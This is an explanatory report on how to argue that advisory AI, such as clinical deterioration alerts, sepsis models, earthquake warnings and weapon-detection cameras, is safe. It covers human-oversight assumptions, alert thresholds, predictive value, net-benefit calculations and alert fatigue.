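# Safety arguments for AI that only warns or advises people

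## What an advisory AI is and what a safety argument must show

An advisory AI is an AI system whose only output is an alert or a recommendation to a person, who then decides whether to act. Hospitals use such systems to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse, or to flag head scans that a radiologist should check for bleeding. Industrial control rooms, employment offices and police forces have used them too, and some AI monitors flag the behaviour of other AI systems for a human to review. An advisory AI can help or harm a patient, a plant or a suspect only through somebody's response, which makes its safety difficult to argue. A developer can test the software before release, but the outcome also depends on, for example, how a nurse with several other patients responds to an alert.

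### Where advice ends

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, Journal of Medical Internet Research, November 2026) proposed a five-level scale of clinical autonomy. At level A0 a system supplies information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares an action, such as a drug order, that goes ahead once a person confirms it. At A3 it acts within fixed bounds without asking about each case, and at A4 it manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes. The levels apply to a particular task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can operate at two levels. For example, a product operates at A1 when it warns of possible sepsis and at A2 when it also fills in the antibiotic order for a doctor to sign. Here, "advisory AI" means AI operating at A1.

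A person decides at both A1 and A2, but inattention has different effects. A distracted doctor who ignores an A1 warning leaves the patient as they were, which may itself be harmful. At A2 the same doctor can release a wrong order with one click. Acting on advice usually takes more work than ignoring it, whereas approving a finished order may take less work than checking it. Liu and Liu therefore require explicit and informed authorisation, case by case, before anything prepared at A2 goes out. For the same reason, evidence gathered on an A1 system does not automatically carry over when the vendor adds a pre-filled order to the same alert.

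Other schemes draw their main line later. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises a draft law that Utah's AI office posted in November 2026. The draft's "assistive" class covers any system that takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's affirmative decision, which would seem to include both A1 and A2. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* likewise places the critical transition where a system starts to execute tasks that people have delegated to it. Both are reasonable places for stricter rules to begin, but the earlier line between A1 and A2 also matters for a safety argument, because people fail in different ways on either side of it.

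### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The claim might be that an alert reduces the number of patients who deteriorate untreated on these wards with this staffing. The evidence might be accuracy tests on old records, response times and a trial. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is usually where the problems are. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, value safety cases largely because writing one exposes unstated assumptions.

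A hazard here is a state of the whole system, including the people in it, that can lead to harm. A deteriorating patient whom nobody is treating is a hazard, whether the software missed the patient or raised an alert that nobody responded to. A wrong number on a screen is not a hazard by itself.

Each case the system watches has one of four outcomes. If the patient is deteriorating, an alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. If the patient is not deteriorating, an alert is a false alarm and no alert is a correct silence. Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-events that do. The base rate is the share of all watched cases in which the event occurs. Together, these three rates determine the positive predictive value, which is the share of the alerts a nurse receives that are correct.

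Two further terms, compliance and reliance, describe how people behave when they use the system. Compliance is responding when the system raises an alert. Reliance is monitoring less closely oneself while the system is silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes it as accepting the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the state of the world. Both terms refer to observable behaviour, whether it comes from trust, habit or overwork. This is useful in a safety case because an assessor can count responses to alerts more easily than measure trust.

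### "A person will catch it"

People usually argue that an advisory AI is safe because a qualified person makes the decision and will therefore catch the system's errors before they do harm.

Habli and his co-authors discuss AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Electronic records cannot capture every way in which a patient loses fluid, so the software might recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. The doctor's review is a real check in this case because the doctor has information that the system lacks.

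But the argument works only for false alarms and bad recommendations, which staff can examine and reject. When the AI misses an event, there is nothing on the screen to examine. Staff will catch the event only if they are still keeping their own watch, and relying on the AI weakens that watch.

Even for bad advice, the safety argument holds only if the person notices the advice, has time to consider it, can judge it, and is free to disagree with it. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, collected cases in which at least one of these conditions was not met. According to the EDPS, the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, assumed that oncologists would catch its mistakes, but many of the doctors had neither the time nor enough understanding of the system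 to challenge it with confidence. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

Philosophers and psychologists have drawn up similar conditions by asking when oversight reduces risk. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes being able to stay attentive through a dull shift) and fitting intentions. The shorter list above omits intentions, which probably belong on it. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, many employees passed automated debt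 notices without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to targets that rewarded volume, which gave employees a reason not to object even though they could have.

Where such conditions fail, citing a human check can do more harm than good in a safety argument, because the check looks like a safeguard on paper. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Frequent human intervention also counts against the software. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises that a system which needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its owners have dealt with the risk.

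Habli and his co-authors describe a dilemma in the condition that the person can judge the advice. Either clinicians take the time to form their own opinion, in which case the system adds little, or they accept its advice blindly and so don't check it. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to measure where a person falls between the two. They divide the uncertainty that remains about the person's choice once the system's output is known by the uncertainty about that choice beforehand. A result of 0 means that the output fully determines the choice, and a result of 1 means that the choice is unrelated to the output.

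Most real use falls between these extremes, so the dilemma is more a reason to measure than a refutation. A clinician can check some alerts closely and accept others with little checking, and may well benefit from doing so. Whether patients are better off depends on the clinician and the software together, and Habli and his co-authors conclude that nobody can assure the software in isolation.

### From event to outcome

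One way to make the joint question easier to answer is to follow a single event to its outcome. The chain has seven links: event, detection, delivery, notice, judgement, action and outcome. For example, a patient starts to deteriorate, the AI detects it, and an alert reaches a device. A nurse notices the alert, the nurse or a doctor judges that it is right, and somebody acts in time. The outcome is whether the patient does better as a result.

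Hospital staff thought in chains like this before they had AI. *The continuum of critical care* describes a "chain of prevention" that runs from staff education through monitoring and recognition to the call for help and the response. The later links often fail. In *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems in Managing Deteriorating Patients*, Difonzo (2019) reviewed studies of how ward staff spot deteriorating patients and summon an emergency team. In nine of the studies, the call was late or never made for between 21.4% and 57% of patients who met the documented criteria for one.

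Better detection did not always help, either. One study in Difonzo's review compared ordinary wards with wards that had automated monitoring. The automated wards recorded vital signs more fully (96% against 74%), but failure to call the team despite documented criteria was more common among their patients (81% against 53%). Some of that gap may be an artefact, because a missed call counts as a failure only if someone recorded the danger sign. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that more detection automatically brings more action.

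The chain reduces to a formula for *D*, the share of events that staff catch in time when the AI is in use:

*D* = *s·r* + *s*(1 − *r*)·*d* + (1 − *s*)·*q*

Here *s* is the AI's sensitivity, *r* is the chance that staff act on an alert for a real event, *d* is the chance that they catch the event anyway after dismissing its alert, and *q* is the chance that they catch an event the AI missed. The first term covers events caught because of an alert, the second those caught despite a dismissed alert, and the third those caught without one. An alert that nobody saw counts as dismissed.

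*r* is the product of the success rates of four links in the chain: delivery, notice, judgement and action. If 95% of alerts arrive, and staff notice 90% of those, judge 85% of those correctly, and act in time on 95% of the ones they judge correctly, *r* is about 0.69. Nearly a third of the alerts for real events then fail to produce the right action in time, even though no single link looks weak.

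*D* must be higher than *h*, the share of events that staff would catch without the AI. A hospital can easily report a sensitivity of 80% without ever measuring *h*. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* makes the same comparison in terms of probability, considering whether a necessary action is more likely with the warning system than without it. It uses the term "reactance" for cases where the action is less likely, so this possibility is more than theoretical to people who study warnings.

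### The ward example

From here on, this report uses an invented example of a hospital with 10,000 ward patients, 200 of whom deteriorate. Without the AI, staff notice 120 of the 200 in time, so *h* is 0.6.

The numbers are round but plausible. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reports that, across 362,926 hospital stays, 4.6% of the patients went from a ward to intensive care or died on a ward, so the invented base rate of 2% is on the low side. A 40% miss rate for staff is within the range that Difonzo reports for late and missing calls.

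Now suppose the hospital installs an AI with a sensitivity of 0.8. This is also plausible, because at their moderate-risk thresholds, the six scores that Edelson and her colleagues compared flagged 70.7% to 84.2% of the patients who later deteriorated. The AI raises an alert for 160 of the 200 and none for the other 40. The table shows what happens to those patients under two sets of assumptions about the staff.

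| | Attentive staff | Overloaded staff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acting on an alert (*r*) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a catch after dismissal (*d*) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a catch when the AI is silent (*q*) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Caught because of an alert | 112 | 64 |
| Caught after dismissal | 12 | 24 |
| Caught with no alert | 20 | 16 |
| Total caught, of 200 | 144 | 104 |
| *D* | 0.72 | 0.52 |

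With the AI, attentive staff catch 24 more patients than they did without it, while overloaded staff catch 16 fewer. The software is the same in both columns, and its score on a test with stored records would be the same too, because such a test measures only *s*. The other three quantities exist only once people are using the system.

If *q* is lower than *h*, staff may have become less vigilant because the AI is also monitoring, or the events the AI misses may be hard ones that staff would have missed anyway. To tell these explanations apart, an assessor needs to know how well staff without the AI perform on the same kind of event. A before-and-after comparison of totals does not show this.

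Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling events from noise, gives some idea of how large a gain to expect. It rates a detector by *d′* (unrelated to the *d* above), the distance in standard deviations between its typical reading for an event and its typical reading for a non-event. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best that a person with *d′*<sub>H</sub> and a yes-or-no alert with *d′*<sub>A</sub> can do together, and found that it is close to

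√(*d′*<sub>H</sub>² + *d′*<sub>A</sub>² − 0.3·*d′*<sub>H</sub>·*d′*<sub>A</sub>)

A person and an alert that each score 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the alert scores only 0.5, the same person can reach only about 1.08 with it. These upper limits assume that the person gives the alert exactly the weight it deserves and that their own information is independent of it. Someone who relies too much on a weak alert can do worse than they would alone. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people tended to give worthless aids too much weight and good ones too little.

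Beating *h* is necessary but it is not enough, because false alarms have costs of their own. If each extra catch averts an amount of harm *b*, and each of *F* false alarms does an amount of harm *c*, the ward comes out ahead only when

200·(*D* − *h*)·*b* > *F·c*

Edelson and her colleagues point out that when false alarms are frequent, staff start to ignore the tool, and the alarms divert nurses and intensive-care beds from patients who need them more. The first effect already lowers *r* in the formula for *D*, so an assessor who also included it in *c* would count it twice. The diverted nurses and beds belong in *c*, along with needless tests and treatment.

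*b* may also be negative. In a randomised trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, more patients at the non-teaching hospitals died with the alerts than without them.

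## Setting the threshold between missed alarms and false alarms

Most warning systems give each case a risk score and raise an alert when the score passes a set value, the alert threshold. In the ward example, a lower threshold would increase the AI's sensitivity, *s*, but also the number of false alarms, *F*. A safety case therefore has to justify the threshold as well as the software.

### One detector, many thresholds

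Signal detection theory represents the scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for patients who are deteriorating and one for patients who are not. Deteriorating patients score higher on average, but some of them look fairly well, and some stable patients look ill. The threshold is a vertical line through both curves, and everyone to the right of it triggers an alert. If the hospital moves the line left, the AI catches more deteriorating patients but raises more false alarms, and moving it right does the opposite. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the developer has to move the curves further apart, for example by adding a blood test to the score's inputs.

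Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen event scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures performance across all thresholds, so it does not help a hospital choose one.

Even with a nearly perfect detector, reducing missed alarms means accepting more false alarms. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) considered a warning system that has every earthquake's exact size and location the moment it starts. Such a system would still make errors, because the shaking at any one spot commonly differs from the prediction by a factor of about two. They simulated 10 million earthquakes for a user who suffers damage when ground acceleration exceeds 20% of gravity. The table shows the results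 at three alert thresholds.

| Alert when the chance of damaging shaking is at least | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 70% |
| 50% | 72% | 31% |
| 90% | 98% | 6% |

The threshold in the middle row misses nearly three quarters of the damaging earthquakes, even though the system warns whenever damage is more likely than not. Most of the missed earthquakes are small or distant ones that shake the ground unexpectedly hard. Small or distant earthquakes rarely do this, but they are so common that they account for most of the damaging shaking.

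### Why most alerts about rare events are false

The number of false alarms likewise depends on how many non-events there are. Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value (PPV) in terms of the sensitivity *s*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *π*:

PPV = *s·π* / (*s·π* + *f*·(1 − *π*))

Suppose the ward AI has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% at setting A. At setting B, which has a higher threshold, the sensitivity is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. Of the 10,000 patients, 200 deteriorate and 9,800 do not.

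| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 160 | 120 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 40 | 80 |
| False alerts | 980 | 196 |
| All alerts | 1,140 | 316 |
| Share of alerts that are correct (PPV) | 14% | 38% |

Setting A produces 980 false alarms (10% of the 9,800 patients who are not deteriorating) and 160 correct ones (80% of the 200 who are). Before any alert, the odds that a patient is deteriorating are 1 to 49. An alert multiplies those odds by *s*/*f*, which is 8 at setting A and 30 at setting B. For half the alerts to be correct, *s*/*f* would have to be 49, which at 60% sensitivity requires a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%.

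The PPV can therefore change a great deal while the detector stays the same. If a developer tested setting A on records in which half the patients were deteriorating, 89% of the alerts would be correct. On a ward where only 20 patients in 10,000 deteriorated, 1.6% would be correct. The PPV of an AI monitor that watches other AI systems for misbehaviour is also lower when the misbehaviour is rare.

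### The cost threshold

A low PPV does not by itself make a threshold wrong, because a miss may be much worse than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that a patient is deteriorating, *C*<sub>false</sub> the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>miss</sub> the cost of a miss. The expected cost of raising an alert is (1 − *p*)·*C*<sub>false</sub>, because the alert is an error only if the patient is fine. The expected cost of silence is *p·C*<sub>miss</sub>. Raising an alert is the cheaper option when *p·C*<sub>miss</sub> is greater than (1 − *p*)·*C*<sub>false</sub>, which rearranges to

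*p* > *C*<sub>false</sub> / (*C*<sub>false</sub> + *C*<sub>miss</sub>)

The threshold depends only on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so an alert is worth raising even for a patient with a 95% chance of being fine. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a surgical example. If missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, a patient should have the procedure only when the risk of cancer is above 1/5.

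The rule works only if *p* is a real probability, meaning that about 5% of the patients the AI rates at 5% deteriorate. Many commercial scores run from 0 to 100 but are not probabilities, so a hospital using one cannot simply enter "4.8" as the threshold.

*C*<sub>miss</sub> is also easy to overstate, because it should count only the harm that an alert would have prevented, which is usually less than the harm of the event. With the attentive staff of the ward example, a deteriorating patient has a 77.5% chance of a timely catch after an alert and a 50% chance without one. The alert therefore prevents 27.5% of the harm, if a timely catch prevents all of it. If an uncaught deterioration is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the ratio in the formula should be 5.5, which raises the threshold to about 15%. With the overloaded staff, whose chances are 55% and 40%, the ratio is 3 and the threshold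 is 25%. The threshold should therefore be higher when an alert does less to change what staff do. The 20-to-1 ratio in the calculations below already counts only the harm that an alert would prevent.

### Comparing settings by net benefit

Decision curve analysis, a method from medical statistics, uses the same reasoning to compare whole systems or settings. It scores each one by its net benefit:

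net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) · *p*<sub>t</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>t</sub>)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alerts, *n* is the number of patients, and *p*<sub>t</sub> is the cost threshold. The last factor equals *C*<sub>false</sub>/*C*<sub>miss</sub>, so at 20 to 1 each false alert cancels a twentieth of a true one. Setting A scores 160/10,000 − (980/10,000)/20, or 0.0111 per patient. Setting B scores 120/10,000 − (196/10,000)/20, or 0.0110. Per 10,000 patients, A is equivalent to about 111 true alerts with no false ones, and B to about 110.

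*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* recommends comparing such scores with those of two crude policies, treating everyone and treating no one. On the ward, never raising an alert scores 0, and raising one for every patient scores −0.029. Both settings score higher than either policy, at least assuming staff respond equally well to each.

The near-tie between A and B holds only close to the 20-to-1 ratio:

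| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cost threshold | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.0062 | 0.0100 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.0111 | 0.0110 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 0.0140 | 0.0116 |

Moving from B to A adds 40 true alerts and 784 false ones, so the two settings are equally good when a miss is 19.6 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, a threshold between them would probably be better than either. If the scores follow bell curves that fit both settings, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a sensitivity of about 71%, and its net benefit would be about 0.0118 when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

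Settings A and B differ in practice despite their near-equal net benefit. A produces 3.6 times as many alerts, and the formula gives every false alarm the same weight, however many came before it that month. If frequent false alarms make nurses slower to respond to the next alert, the formula overstates A's net benefit.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes one of the most widely used electronic health records in the US, released a model in 2018 that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts on 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Wong told MedCity News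 (2021) that the model had "minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was over what counts as an event. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are a poor guide to when sepsis begins. Sensitivity depends on how an event is defined as well as on the software, so a safety case has to state the definition it uses.

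Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site to give 60% sensitivity. At that setting, 13% to 26% of the second version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the first version's. The second version was better at every site and every threshold. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version.

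One site needed a threshold score of 14 to reach 60% sensitivity, and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could end up with very different rates of misses and false alarms. The share of alerts that were correct also depended on how common sepsis was. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the AUC was 0.92 and 20% of alerts were correct. The AUC was lower at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.85, but 26% of alerts were correct there, where sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients analysed.

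The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, which excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the sensitivity there was about 42%. The PPV may also be too high, because doctors were already seeing the alerts and may have ordered more cultures and antibiotics in response. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived.

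*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying the second version while it ran silently at three Massachusetts hospitals. The researchers used the untuned model with a threshold score of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Counting each of the 31,951 hospital stays once, they found a sensitivity of 62% and six false alerts for every true one. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a nurse may see several alerts about one patient. When the researchers instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals that report only the per-stay figure will underestimate the workload.

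The same threshold also led to a higher rate of missed cases and a lower rate of false alarms among young adults than among older patients. Among patients under 34, sensitivity was 35% and the false-alarm rate was 0.8%. Among those over 69, sensitivity was 67% and the false-alarm rate was 32%. This difference may be reasonable, since sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, but a hospital that looks only at the average figures would not see it.

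### Earthquake alerts and the price of waiting

Detectors can often improve by waiting for more data, but in an earthquake, waiting leaves people less time to take cover. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) describes how Google's system detects the first, fast-moving waves through the motion sensors in Android phones and tries to warn people before the slower, more damaging waves arrive. The first few seconds of data are a poor guide to the earthquake's final size. The system sends a quiet "BeAware" alert when it expects light shaking, and a loud "TakeAction" alert that fills the phone's screen when it expects stronger shaking.

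On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey at 04:17. According to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*, the system estimated the magnitude at 4.5 after seven seconds, and its estimate never rose above 4.9. An earthquake of 4.9 releases roughly 20,000 times less energy than one of 7.8. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent only 469 TakeAction alerts, although about 10 million people were close enough to need one. Another half a million people received the quiet alert, which does not override a phone's Do Not Disturb and so was unlikely to wake anyone.

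A lower threshold for the loud alarm would have helped only a little. Even if every quiet alert had been loud, the alarm would have reached about a twentieth of the people who needed it, because the system estimated that the earthquake was too small to affect the rest. Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and simulated the same earthquake, which produced 10 million TakeAction alerts. That is a large improvement, but it is weak evidence about the next earthquake because they made the changes after studying this one.

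The choice of threshold matters more with a better detector. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) replayed recordings from Turkey's seismic stations through an algorithm that the US warning system uses. The algorithm also underestimated the earthquake, with a peak estimate of 6.7, but it produced its first estimate within five seconds. If the system had alerted everyone for whom it expected even weak or light shaking, some areas with strong shaking would have had up to 20 seconds of warning after delays in delivery to phones. A low threshold partly compensates for early estimates that are too small, but it also alerts many people who will feel little shaking.

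The right threshold depends on what the recipient does with the warning. Minson and colleagues give the example of a printer whose presses jam in strong shaking, causing $1,000 of damage, unless they are shut down first, which costs $200. A false alarm costs $200. A missed alarm costs $800 more than a correct alert, because the printer still pays $200 for the shutdown when the alert is correct. The printer should therefore act when the probability of strong shaking is above 200/(200 + 800), or 20%. Getting under a desk takes almost no effort, which justifies a much lower threshold. For someone whose potential loss is 100 times the cost of acting, lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% raises the share of losses that the system prevents, net of the cost of acting, from 28% to 80%, even though 79% of the alerts are then false. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million,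 so Minson and colleagues doubt that earthquake alerts should trigger one.

Phone users seem to tolerate false alarms well. Stogaitis reports that in Google's survey, 79% of people who received an alert but felt no shaking still rated it very helpful. But annoyed users may have been less likely to answer, or may already have turned the alerts off.

### When a false alarm endangers someone

The main harms of a false alarm on a ward are usually lost time and needless tests, but a false report of a gun can bring armed police. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes a case at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, where software from the company Omnilert searches camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged a student holding a bag of crisps. According to a lawsuit four students filed in November 2026, officers arrived with guns drawn, made the teenagers kneel,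 and handcuffed and searched them.

The school system had already caught the error. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. The school's principal had received the alert only for information, but at 7:17 reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. The state's inspector general for education found that someone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The Banner reports that the principal did not notice the message until after speaking to the police.

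A higher threshold would probably not have prevented this. The lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. By the cost rule, it should have stayed silent at that probability only if a false alarm were more than nine times as harmful as a missed gun. But the 90% may not be reliable. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the software's initial detections, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on to the schools required a call to the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one initial detection in 2,500 required a police call. Some of the others were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were errors. Even so, the figures are a reason not to read the software's score as the chance that the police are needed.

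The harm from a false alarm here depends mostly on who acts on it. If a trained reviewer dismisses the image, the false alarm takes a minute of work, and a low threshold makes sense. Sending armed officers should require much stronger evidence. The county's procedure had a sensitive detector followed by a human check, but 15 people received the Kenwood alert, and one of them could start a police response without going through that check. In a safety case, an assessor would have to assume the harm of wrongly sending armed officers for every alert that can reach the police in this way.

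Making the software less sensitive increases the risk that it will miss a real weapon. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's weapon. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Who should choose the ratio

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* points out that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm are unknown in most medical applications. Any threshold still implies a ratio between the two, so whoever sets the threshold also chooses the ratio. A hospital that uses the vendor's default accepts the vendor's judgment of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, usually without seeing it written down.

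A vendor, a hospital and a patient may each prefer a different threshold. The vendor does not pay for the nurses' time, and a missed death may damage its reputation more than a thousand needless alerts, so it will probably lean towards a low threshold. The hospital pays for every response and may prefer a high threshold because it is short of staff. A safety case should distinguish that constraint, which is real, from the claim that misses matter less. Patients also differ from one another. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can each have their own threshold for treatment. Someone who would welcome any extra blood test might want an alert at 2% risk, while a frail patient who dreads intensive care might want one only at 20%.

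Recipients of earthquake alerts could each have their own threshold, because one person's alert doesn't affect the neighbours. Ward patients share the same nurses, so an alert for one patient takes time from the others. The hospital is therefore the most natural body to set the ratio, since only it can see the whole workload. But it should do so with the clinicians who answer the alerts and with patients, who bear the harm from both kinds of error. Schools should likewise involve their students, since the software at Kenwood was meant to protect students and a false alarm put them at risk.

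A committee is unlikely to agree on exactly how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm, and it does not always need to. It can agree on a range, record the reasons, and check whether the same setting has the higher net benefit across the whole range. On the example ward, a range of 25 to 50 would favour A over B, and a range of 5 to 15 would favour B. If the committee can only narrow the range to between 10 and 50, it cannot choose on net benefit alone, and the hospital would have to find out how its nurses cope with 1,140 alerts compared with 316.

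## How too many alerts reduce the response to each one

Nurses on the example ward may respond less readily to each alert under setting A, which produces 1,140 alerts, than under setting B, which produces 316. Alert fatigue occurs when people respond less to alerts because the alerts are numerous, repetitive or often false. In the formula for *D*, it lowers *r*, the chance that staff act on an alert for a real event.

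Suppose staff act on 50% of the correct alerts at setting A and 80% at setting B. Like the attentive staff described earlier, they catch a quarter of the patients whose alerts they dismiss and half of those for whom the AI raises no alert.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 160 | 120 |
| Caught because of an alert | 80 | 96 |
| Caught after dismissal | 20 | 6 |
| Caught with no alert | 20 | 40 |
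| Total caught, of 200 | 120 | 142 |

At these response rates, staff catch more patients with the less sensitive setting. With Setting A, they catch no more than the 120 patients they caught without the AI, and they also receive 980 false alarms.

B would still be better if the difference in response were much smaller. If staff act on half of A's correct alerts, B catches more patients overall once staff act on more than 56% of its correct alerts. Staff catch half of the patients the AI misses, which partly offsets B's lower sensitivity. If staff responded equally well at both settings, A would catch more patients, provided they acted on more than a third of the correct alerts. The hospital therefore needs to know how far the response falls, and why.

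### Overload, desensitisation and distrust

People use "alert fatigue" for at least three mechanisms. In overload, staff have more alerts and other work than they have time for, so they leave some alerts unexamined. In desensitisation, an alert attracts less attention each time people see it, even if it is usually right. In learned distrust, people discover that most alerts are false and discount the next one.

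| Mechanism | When the response should fall | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | When there are many alerts or much other work, even if the alerts are correct | Compare the same person's responses in busy and quiet periods |
| Desensitisation | As time passes after an alert's introduction, even if its number and accuracy stay the same | Follow the response to one new alert for months |
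| Learned distrust | When a larger share of alerts is false, even if there are no more of them | Vary the share of correct alerts and hold their number constant |

Lowering a threshold can cause both overload and distrust, because it produces more alerts and makes a smaller share of them correct. If staff then respond less to each alert, the hospital cannot tell which mechanism is responsible, and the remedies differ. An extra nurse may relieve overload but does little about distrust. A new colour or sound might counter desensitisation, but it won't make a false alert more useful.

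### Evidence from clinics and hospitals

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested overload and desensitisation using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a vaccine was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

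To test for overload, the researchers compared clinicians by how many patients they saw, how ill those patients were, and how many alerts appeared per visit. They also counted repeats, alerts the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. To test for desensitisation, they followed six newly introduced reminders, expecting clinicians to accept them less often after the first months.

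Clinicians accepted alerts less often when they received more of them, but the number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate for reminders, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats with a 10% lower rate. There was little evidence for the hypothesis that clinicians become desensitised to a reminder over time. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of the six new reminders, which was for flu vaccination in patients over 65. That fall probably occurred because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on.

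The 30% fall in acceptance may reflect limited time more than lost attention. A clinician who has time to accept only one reminder per visit accepts 33% of them when there are three and 25% when there are four, a fall of a quarter. On either explanation, an extra reminder mostly displaces another. If the acceptance rate falls by 30% when the number of reminders rises from three to four, clinicians accept slightly fewer reminders per visit than before.

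The study compared clinicians with one another, so it cannot show that a given clinician would accept more reminders after some were removed. It also does not show whether learned distrust explains the result. There were more than a million alerts, too many to check by hand, so Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. Clinicians might accept fewer alerts when many are repeats because reading them takes time, or because they have learned that repeats are rarely useful.

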